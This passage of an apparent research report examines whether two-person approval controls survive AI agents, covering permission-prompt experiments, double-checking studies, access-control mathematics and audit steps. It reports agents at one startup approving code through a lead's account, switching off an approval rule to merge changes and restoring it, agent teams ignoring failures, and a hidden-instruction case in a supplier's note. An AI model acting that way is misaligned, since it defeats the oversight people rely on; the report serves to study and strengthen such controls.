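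Even there, the agent was not strictly necessary. Most of those approvals went through a simple script, which anyone with access to Manji's account could have run years earlier. Agents make this kind of substitution more tempting because an agent that has read the code can produce a plausible review. A team that would never let a script approve its work may accept that review.

The gap most due to agents is that a person can request work from an agent that has its own account and then approve that work. Older bots did a narrow job, such as updating packages, so Ana could not have asked one to rewrite the invoice page and then approved the result. GitHub does not count the requester's approval of Copilot's work, which suggests that the company took the problem seriously. But there is no published incident in which someone got a harmful change through this way, and no estimate of how many companies'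 own agents allow it.

Many of the reductions are decisions by someone with the authority to lower the number of approvals, rather than faults. For example, an administrator may let Copilot give a required approval, or a customer of Interactive Brokers may authorise autonomous trading. Anthropic publicly announced its change of default in Claude Code. These decisions may be unwise, and a written policy of "two approvals" becomes misleading if nobody updates it. The remedy is to update the policy or reverse the decision, rather than to look for a hidden way around the control.

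The evidence is strongest for these open changes, because vendors describe them in their own documentation. The evidence that agents use existing gaps is reasonably good, though it relies on Amazon's account of a single role. The evidence that agents create new gaps consists mainly of two weeks of records from one company and features that vendors have built to prevent the problem. None of it supports the stronger claim that agent software generally defeats a working two-person control. An agent, like a human user, must still wait for the second approval if software enforces it at the point where the action takes effect and accepts it only from a person who did not instruct the agent.

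| How the second person disappears | What the agent contributes | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inherits its operator's permissions | Uses an existing gap, perhaps far more often | The Kiro outage, if Amazon's account of the role is right |
| Requester approves work from the agent's own account | Largely creates the gap | GitHub's rule against it for Copilot; no published incident |
| Automated reviewer that an administrator has allowed | Fills a slot that the administrator opened | GitHub's documentation |
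| Automated reviewer working through a colleague's account | Creates the gap in practice, though a script could do the same | 71 of 263 merges at Bashi AI |
| Standing authorisation replaces approval of each action | Acts within permission that someone gave openly | Vendors' settings and announcements |
| Agent's connection bypasses the form or ticket | Uses an existing gap | Documented interfaces; Amazon's outage of 5 March shows a similar gap with no known agent |
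| One person runs agents in several roles | Makes an old gap easier to use | No published incident |

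## Do human approvals catch what they are meant to catch?

Software can make every change wait for Ben, but his approval prevents harm only if he notices what is wrong. In three experiments from 2026, people approved between 24% and 86% of the agent actions they should have refused, depending on the setting. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the one serious fault in five that Ana and Ben were assumed to miss earlier. None of the experiments tested a colleague reading a pull request, so they are better evidence about permission prompts than about code review.

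### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment comparing people with the classifier, the AI model that now reviews commands in their place. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

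Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low refusal rate, since they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

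The testers worked in a test environment and had no customers or data of their own to lose, so Ana might read more carefully on her company's systems than they did. The published catch rates cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked few real commands, but that was measured in a separate test. Anthropic was also testing its own product to justify a decision it was announcing.

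The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run a helper package that secretly sends data to an attacker.

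Anthropic's usage data support the experiment's result, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. But they also reject harmless plans that solve the wrong problem, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how well they spot danger.

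Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

These users had real work at stake, unlike the testers. However, both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the monitoring flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto-mode percentage falls even if auto mode prevents nothing. Users who kept manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

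### What a second check adds

The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers each catch that share and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. If they both miss the same commands, they still catch only 13.6%. Most real pairs probably fall in between. Even with unrelated misses, it would take sixteen such reviewers to match the classifier.

In Anthropic's paired results, a human tester and the classifier checked the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

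If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, or about 5%. This percentage is imprecise because it is based on so few catches, but it is consistent with the idea that commands the classifier misses often look harmless to people too.

It also matters who has the final say. If the classifier only referred suspicious commands to the tester for a decision, and the referral changed nobody's answer, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked. The warning would presumably make some testers look harder and block more, but they could still approve commands the classifier had flagged.

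| Who checks the 1,053 dangerous commands | Commands stopped |
|---|---|
| One person | 143 (13.6%) |
| Two people whose misses are unrelated | About 25% |
| Two people who miss the same commands | 13.6% |
| The classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| The classifier and one person, either of whom can block | 943 (89.6%) |
| The classifier refers commands to one person, who decides as before | 137 (13.0%) |

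In an experiment with a different kind of agent, people approved many of the unrequested actions that software had referred to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. For one group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants, who approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Not all of those approvals were mistakes. For example, 84% of the group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might welcome.

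### What reviewers see, and how often something is wrong

In another group, people had to approve every action themselves, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that seven of Yan's eighteen actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people checking mammograms and airport baggage tend to miss rare targets. Airports add images of fake weapons to the scans so that threats appear more often. A company could similarly plant known faults in Ben's review queue, as long as they can't be merged even if he approves them.

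Reviewers also need to see why an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

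Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Showing the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps cut this to 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect cut it to 24.2%, although the difference from the log could be due to chance. Participants with the linked display also approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%.

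On these figures, giving one approver better information would catch more harmful requests than adding a second approver. Two people with the conventional prompt, each catching 45% of harmful requests, would together catch about 70% if their misses were unrelated. One person with the linked display caught 76%. The total time would be about the same, because the median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the linked display.

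Many current prompts show too little for a reviewer to judge even a simple command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

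### Advice from software

Ben may read an AI review of a change before he looks at the code. This may expose him to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the results do not predict error rates with a real product, but they show that expertise only partly protects against the bias.

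The effect on code review seems to be milder. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers were given reviews written by a language model. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. In a survey reported by *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower.

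GitHub advises running Copilot's review before a person looks at the code. This clears away small faults, but it may also make Ben more likely to overlook a serious one that Copilot missed. For risky changes, he could read the code first and open the AI's comments afterwards.

### When two people check the same thing

Hospitals have required second checks for decades, with modest results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of those doses. Nurses skipped or failed to complete only 6.5% of the required checks, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse had shared information that could influence the other's answer. The required double-checks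 took 6.4 minutes each on average and did not clearly reduce errors.

Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose. Perhaps a second look helps most when something about the dose has already worried someone. The nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful to begin with.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse seems to have prevented about 29% of errors. If she had caught four errors in five, as Ben does in the optimistic example, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6.

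*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that double-checking still lacks good evidence. It describes two problems that could also affect code review. Each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a team than alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system, either alone or in pairs. People in pairs who expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as they did alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

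A second approver can still help even if working in pairs leads to loafing. Anthropic's testers, working alone, caught 13.6% of the commands. If they had worked in pairs, each had caught a quarter fewer, and their misses had been unrelated, a pair would have caught about 19%.

Code reviewers usually work one after the other. Cymek tested this arrangement with pairs of people who searched images for rare targets. When the second searcher could not see the first's marks, neither searcher made less effort than someone working alone. When the marks were visible, the second searcher spent less time searching than the first. Pairs found more targets than individuals whether or not the second searcher could see the marks.

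On GitHub, a later reviewer can normally see an earlier reviewer's approval and comments. A company that requires two approvals, as Amazon did for critical systems during its 90-day reset, would probably gain more from the second reviewer if it hid each reviewer's verdict from the other until both had answered. It could also tell each reviewer which faults they had missed.

### Teams of agents can also leave a problem to each other

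Several AI reviewers do not necessarily provide independent checks either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which mattered more.

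With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

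Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents and so found fewer of its failures. When agents in a team did notice a failure, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap in that task.

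Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with the power to change any part of it. The experiments tested only Claude models on tasks with conflicting goals, so other teams of agents may behave differently. Still, replacing Ben with three AI reviewers would not necessarily triple a company's protection.

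### The case for fewer human approvals

Some people conclude from results like these that human approval is a formality, so counting approvals is a poor measure of safety. If Ben approves nearly everything, requiring his approval causes delay and records who approved each action, but adds little safety. They would rely on automated checks, or require human decisions only at the few points where those decisions matter most.

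After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries recommended human checks at a few chosen points. They reasoned that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. They proposed matching human involvement to an action's risk, its sensitivity and how easily someone could reverse it. People would approve some actions in advance, monitor others and review others in batches. A company could relax the approvals as an agent proved reliable.

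For permission prompts, the evidence favours automated checks. Anthropic's classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and the testers caught very few that it missed. But those commands were clearly dangerous. An automated reviewer has more difficulty when an action is wrong only because it breaks a rule the reviewer hasn't been given.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. In one maintenance task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's. Across such tasks, the automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions. Of the 143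 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls.

After Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Ben might know whose files the agent is about to delete, which is a good reason to ask him, but writing the rule down once would save him from having to catch the mistake each time.

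The evidence for saving human approval for a few important decisions is less direct. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires, without testing real people, and found that sending the reviewer every action can be less safe than sending only a few. Users also reject plans more readily than commands, which is consistent with the idea.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own. A third group of participants set standing rules in advance and then received about 11 prompts each instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action. The comparison is rough because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared. Whoever chooses which actions need approval can also choose badly. For example, if software sorts the actions and treats a dangerous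 one as routine, no person is asked to approve it.

### The case for a second person

The other side argues that a second person also limits what one individual can do alone, which an error rate does not measure. Anthropic's testers failed to notice a harmful command, but none of them was trying to cause harm. Suppose Ana wants to send her company's customer database to a competitor. Auto mode has strict rules against sending secrets outside the company, but Anthropic says a user who wants to do this anyway can leave auto mode or run the command herself. Unless the company has blocked those routes, the minimum number of people needed is 1, whether the classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands or all of them.

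Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions cannot settle this point either, because it counted only harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It would leave out harm that a dishonest user told the agent to cause.

This is a sound argument for involving someone other than Ana, but it does not show that Ben would stop her. She could succeed without his help if he wasn't paying attention. If he caught harmful changes at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she could get a single change past him about 86% of the time, and probably more often if she disguised it. Repeated misuse would be riskier. If each attempt independently had a 13.6% chance of detection, Ben would have about a 77% chance of catching her at least once in ten attempts.

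Ana could lose her job if she is caught once, so even an unreliable reviewer may deter a fraud that requires many small payments. The same reviewer offers little protection against one large theft. The strength of the deterrent is unknown because the calculation uses a catch rate from a different task, and none of these experiments tested people who were misusing their own access.

A company can accept both arguments. It can let software check every command, because people catch few problems there, and require Ben's approval for a merge or payment, which Ana should not be able to make alone. Ben would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but he would still need to see the evidence and be free to refuse.

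Software can also limit Ana if she cannot instruct it, switch it off or bypass it. A spending cap that only the finance department can change limits her without anyone reading each payment. It does not limit someone in finance who can raise it alone.

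## How can the number of people required be calculated?

A policy may require two people to approve a large payment, but if one finance employee can both raise the spending cap and send the money, only one person is needed. To calculate the actual number, a company has to consider everything a person could do to make the payment happen, including changing the rules.

Research on access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, defines exactly how many users a task needs. That definition assumes each user is a different person. One person can now direct several accounts through agents, so the method below adds a step to count the people directing the accounts.

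### The k-user definition

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, start from the permissions a sensitive task needs, p₁ to pₙ. Their policy requires at least k users for the task, where k is more than 1 and at most n. A system meets the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. In symbols, every choice of k − 1 users must satisfy

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

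where perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds. In other words, if a group is even one person too small, its members lack at least one permission, however they pool what they have.

One example is a purchase with four steps: ordering, recording the invoice, checking the goods and authorising payment. The company's policies require at least three people for the whole purchase, and two different people for ordering and authorising payment. Alice can check goods and authorise payments, Bob can order and record invoices, and Carl can only order. Nobody can both order and authorise payment, so the company meets its two-person policy. But it fails the three-person policy because Alice and Bob could complete all four steps without anyone else.

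To test a two-user policy, a program checks whether any single user holds every permission. For a three-user policy, it checks every pair of users. A company with 1,000 users has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. For a six-user policy, the program might have to check groups of five, and 1,000 users can form about 8.25 trillion of those.

Li and colleagues prove that checking whether a policy holds is coNP-complete in general. Finding one group that is too small but holds all the permissions shows at once that the policy fails. Proving that no such group exists is harder, and computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. The paper's proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets can together contain every item on a list. Here each user is a set and the permissions are the items. The difficulty grows quickly only with k, the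 number of people required, and approval rules rarely require more than two or three. A company will usually find it harder to compile an accurate list of permissions than to do the calculation.

Many systems use a simpler rule that forbids anyone from holding two particular roles, such as warehouse and accounting. Software can check this quickly, one user at a time. However, Li and colleagues show that checking whether a set of these rules guarantees the required number of users is also coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two. If a single role carries every permission, a company can pass all its role checks and still let one person complete the task.

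The definition also only covers the permissions people hold at a single moment. Suppose Bob places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Forbidding two roles in the same login session has a similar weakness, because Bob can log out and return in the other role.

### When different steps need different people

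Ana and Ben may each have permission to write code and to approve it, so under the k-user definition either could complete a merge alone. A pull request still takes two people because a rule bars its author from approving it. Researchers call this kind of rule a workflow constraint, where a workflow is a fixed set of steps that people carry out to finish a task.

*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, by Wang and Li, gives the example of a university grant proposal that has five steps but needs four people. One person must write the proposal, a second must prepare the budget, a third must check it against regulations, and a fourth must review the accounts and submit the proposal. Neither the third nor the fourth person may have a conflict of interest with the writer.

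*Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with six users and four steps. One user has permission for all four steps, so checking permissions alone gives a minimum of one person. But the constraints require one person to do the first two steps, another to do the third and someone else to do the fourth, so the minimum is three. The paper also allows for steps triggered by "a software agent acting under the control of a human user", so the idea of tracing software's actions to the person directing it predates today's agents.

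Most of this research is about whether the available staff can finish a workflow without breaking its rules. Wang and Li prove that this problem is NP-complete even if the only rules are that certain steps need different people. It becomes manageable when there are few steps, as in most purchases and merges. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) treats finding the minimum number of users as a separate, smaller line of work. *Impact of Multiple t-t SMER Constraints on Minimum User Requirement in RBAC* (2014) shows that finding this minimum under several role exclusions is also NP-complete, and proposes an approximate method.

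According to the same research, the number should not be set too high, because the work stops if too few people are available. Dos Santos and Ranise note that an administrator may then grant someone extra permissions that violate the original policy. Wang and Li therefore also test whether a workflow can still finish when a given number of people are absent.

### Five steps for a system with agents

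The method below combines these ideas and applies them to people instead of accounts. It gives minimum people for one kind of action.

1. List every route to the point of effect. Include emergency overrides, direct connections to the system behind a form, large orders split into small ones, and changes to the setting that guards the action.
2. For each step on a route, list the accounts that can perform it. Note any limits that the software enforces, such as a ban on approval from the author's account.
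3. Replace each account with the people who can direct it.
4. For each route, find the smallest group of people who can get every step done within those limits.
5. Take the smallest of these numbers across all the routes.

If R(x) is the set of routes to an action x, the result is

minimum people(x) = min over r in R(x) of the size of the smallest group that can complete r.

The per-action count uses the same lists but includes only the required approvers and leaves out changes to the settings.

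Replacing accounts with people takes the most judgement. A person can direct an agent's account by instructing the agent, holding the account's password, or editing files that the agent takes instructions from. If two people can each instruct the agent alone, only one of them is required. If the agent acts only when both agree, both are required. An automated reviewer that approves without anyone's involvement doesn't add to the number of people required.

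If Ana directs two agents, they count as one person, even if one writes the code and the other approves it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation of duties turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another. It quotes an industry analysis, according to which humans cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

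Editing the documents an agent relies on can also be a way to get an action approved. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that approves a supplier under an old risk threshold because its search returned an archived policy. Someone who can edit the policy could cause the same mistake on purpose. If the agent's approval is enough to place an order, anyone who can request the purchase and change the threshold without another person's approval can place the order alone.

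The closest published measure is the size of the smallest set of signers who can authorise an action, which *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* calls the "authority cut". It relies on three assumptions: a different party controls each credential, nobody shares or forges one, and every request passes through the check. The five steps are mostly for checking whether these assumptions hold and, if they don't, working out how many people are required.

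The study also supports leaving the agent's good behaviour out of the calculation. When the authorisation was invalid, two of the four models still requested the forbidden action in more than half of the trials. The software that checks signatures blocked all of these requests. This result follows from the design of the check, so it doesn't show that such checks are well built in practice. But if a check is sound and nobody can get around it, the number of signers required stays the same however badly the model behaves.

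### Ana, Ben and Chen

Suppose Ana, Ben and their colleague Chen can all write code, approve changes and merge them. The code host requires one approval from an account other than the author's, and at first nobody can change that rule alone.

If Ana, Ben and Chen all work by hand, each has one account. Ana cannot approve a change she wrote, so Ben or Chen must. A change therefore needs at least 2 people.

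Now Ana's agent writes the change under its own account, and Ana approves it. The host accepts the approval because it comes from a different account. Ana directs both accounts, so the minimum number of people required is 1.

If the host ignores Ana's approval because she requested the work, Ben or Chen must approve, and the minimum returns to 2. But if Ana has another agent whose approval counts, she can ask it to approve the change, and the minimum is 1 again.

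If the company lets an automated reviewer give the required approval, any of the three can write a change and have it merged without a colleague, so the minimum number of people required is 1.

Finally, suppose that only people can approve and the host doesn't count the requester's approval, but Ben alone can change the rule. He can set the required number of approvals to zero, merge his own change and restore the rule. The minimum is therefore 1, even when he leaves the rule unchanged.

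| Arrangement | Per-action count | Minimum people | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work by hand | 1 | 2 | Any two of them |
| Ana's agent writes the change and Ana's approval counts | 1 | 1 | Ana |
| Ana's agent writes the change and the host discounts Ana's approval | 1 | 2 | Any two of them |
| An automated reviewer may approve | 0 | 1 | Any one of them |
| The rule is intact, but Ben alone can change it | 1 | 1 | Ben |

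It helps to name the people as well as count them. When Ben controls the rule, Ana and Chen still need a colleague, but Ben does not. A company might accept that if Ben is its chief engineer and somebody else watches for changes to the rule, but it should not describe the arrangement as a two-person control.

Agents have used this route at Bashi AI, the startup where agent sessions approved code through the technical lead's account. Manji reports that on 25 September 2026 one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session exempted administrators from the rule, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. Checking the settings that morning and again that evening would not have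 revealed the change.

Manji recommends allowing only people to change these protections. That would stop an agent from switching off a rule on its own initiative, but the minimum stays at 1 if one person can still change the rule alone.

A two-person rule therefore holds only if changing it also takes two people. The exception would be if Chen could change the rule but not write or merge code, because Chen would then need a colleague to make use of the change. In practice, though, someone who can change the rule can often grant access too, including to themselves.

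The same test applies to permission to change the rule. If Ben and Chen must both agree to change it, but Ben alone can appoint administrators, he can appoint his own agent and have it agree to the change with him. The company has to check who controls each such permission until it reaches a setting that no one person can change. Two people can also agree to switch the rule off and leave it off. Each merge then takes only one person, so the company needs to recalculate the number whenever the rule changes.

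Closing one route to approval may not raise the minimum number of people required. Suppose Ana can approve her agent's work, the automated reviewer can approve anything, and Ben can change the rule alone. If the company turns off only the automated reviewer, the minimum is still 1, because Ana and Ben can each still act alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which looks for the smallest group of agents able to break a safety rule, offers a useful measure in its "interdiction number," the smallest number of elements that must be removed to block every such group. Ana's company would have to close all three routes before the minimum rose to 2.

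Requiring two administrators also means planning for absences. If Ben and Chen are the only two, nobody can change the rule while either is away, even in an emergency. If the company added a third administrator and required any two to agree, it could still change the rule with one person absent.

### Summarising many actions

A company whose agents take thousands of actions a month needs a summary of how many distinct people are behind those actions, but no standard measure of this seems to exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, includes the "human intervention rate", which is how often a supervisor has to step in. But a high rate could mean that many people check the agent's work or that one person keeps correcting it.

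The following is a proposal, not an established measure. For all the actions that reached the point of effect in a given period, a company would report three things:

- the shares with a per-action count of 0, 1, and 2 or more, at each level of severity
- the share that one person could have completed alone, also by severity
- the gap between the number in the written policy and the calculated number

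Severity should reflect how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo. The table shows invented figures for one month at Ana's company.

| Severity | Actions | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Count of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as edits to internal notes | 9,000 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Medium, such as ordinary merges | 900 | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| High, such as large payments and database deletions | 100 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
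| All | 10,000 | 83.8% | 15.4% | 0.9% |

We can learn very little about safety from the bottom row, because most of the nearly 84% of actions that needed no approval were edits that anyone could reverse. The row for high-severity actions matters more. If the written policy requires two approvals for each of these, 60 of the 100 had too few; 50 lacked one approval and ten lacked both. An average would hide those ten. The company could also improve its overall figures by asking people to approve more edits to internal notes, but this would waste their time and protect nothing important.

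Agents that split their work can also distort the table. Ana's five laptop orders, for example, might appear as five medium-severity actions instead of one large purchase. The company should group actions that serve the same request before assigning a severity.

Bashi AI shows why the gap between the number of people a rule implies and the calculated minimum should be reported as a separate figure. Its rule implied two people, and all 263 merges in Manji's two weeks of October records formally met it. But the technical lead's account could approve, merge and change the rule throughout that time. The calculated minimum was therefore 1 for every merge, a gap of one person, although this doesn't mean that one person acted alone 263 times.

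### What the calculation misses

The calculation gives the number of people who must take part, but it can't predict how readily they would agree to do something wrong. A minimum of 2 forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, and Wang and Li point out that this is much easier if the second person is a close relative. A company can calculate a stricter number by counting people with a known conflict of interest as one person. If Ana and Ben are married, a change that one writes and the other approves would then count as involving only 1 person.

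Pressure from a superior is similar but works in one direction. If Ana is Ben's manager, she may be able to get his approval just by asking for it. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012) extends the mathematics of workflows to rules about who is senior to whom, so a company could write such a rule and check it. The rule might require someone who does not report to Ana to approve her changes. An organisation chart leaves out friendships, favours and fear of losing a job, so the stricter number is also only an estimate.

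Shared accounts are easier to handle if the company knows about them. If Ana and Ben both use an account, it counts as one that either of them can direct, which may lower the minimum. If nobody knows who has the password, the company can only give a range for the minimum. Past approvals that an agent may have decided, like those at Bashi AI, belong under "unknown".

Routes that nobody has listed are a more basic problem. As *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) explains, no algorithm can always decide whether someone could ever obtain a given permission if the system's rules for changing permissions are unrestricted. A search can prove that a route exists by finding one, but not having found one yet doesn't prove that none exists. Real systems often have more restricted rules. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025)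 study a newer access-control model in which the problem is decidable but still coNP-complete. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, although realistic rules against combining certain attributes can slow it almost to its worst case.

A missed route can only make the calculated number too high. If the answer is 1, the company can confirm it by testing the route. An answer of 2 means only that nobody has found a route that needs just one person, and a new connection or software update may create one.

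People can also approve actions without reviewing them. The calculation does not account for review time, so two people who each approve a change within three seconds satisfy a two-person rule just as they would if they spent an hour on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing them with harmless but incorrect proposals that software blocks before they take effect. A company could publish the number of approvers alongside the share of test errors they catch.

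Even careful approvers may rely on the same false information. The people who signed away Bybit's cryptocurrency all looked at the same altered web page. One version of the measure in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* counts "failure domains" instead of agents. If the signers were grouped into one domain because that page could mislead them all, they would count as one approver, however many keys the wallet required.

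## How can an outsider check the number?

Ana's company may calculate that every merge needs two people, but a customer or regulator has no reason to trust the claim without checking it. Financial auditors check such claims by asking whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and whether it did work during the period they are examining. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for audits of internal control, calls the first design effectiveness and the second operating effectiveness.

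A control can pass the test of design and fail the test of operation, or the reverse. In Manji's study of Bashi AI, every merge met the approval rule, but the rule was badly designed because agents could approve in a person's name. Another company might have a sound rule that two administrators switched off for a week to clear a backlog. The minimum number of people calculated in the previous section describes the control's design, so an outsider needs records to check whether the control operated as designed.

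Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail, even if no error has occurred. By the same reasoning, an auditor can report that Ben is able to merge code alone even if he has never done so.

### An audit in seven steps

AS 2201 is about company accounts, but its methods suit agents' actions too. The following procedure is an adaptation, not an established standard.

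1. List the actions that had an effect outside the agent's workspace. Take the list from the systems where the effects happened, such as the code host, the broker or the bank, because the agent's own log may omit actions that bypassed the harness.
2. Draw a random sample from the list, and a separate sample of the most harmful kinds of action.
3. Trace each sampled action to the approvals that allowed it.
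4. Identify the person behind each account, including whoever instructed the agent.
5. Confirm that each approval came after the last change to the action's content.
6. Review every change to the approval settings during the period, and find out who made it.
7. Run authorised test actions that should stop and wait for a second person.

A useful first step is a walkthrough, in which an auditor follows one transaction from start to finish using the same documents and software as the staff. The auditor might follow Ana's invoice fix from her instruction to the live page, asking Ana and Ben what they do at each point. This can reveal a missing control or a route the company forgot to list.

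The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control oneself. Asking is never enough on its own, so the auditor needs more than Ben's assurance that he reads every change.

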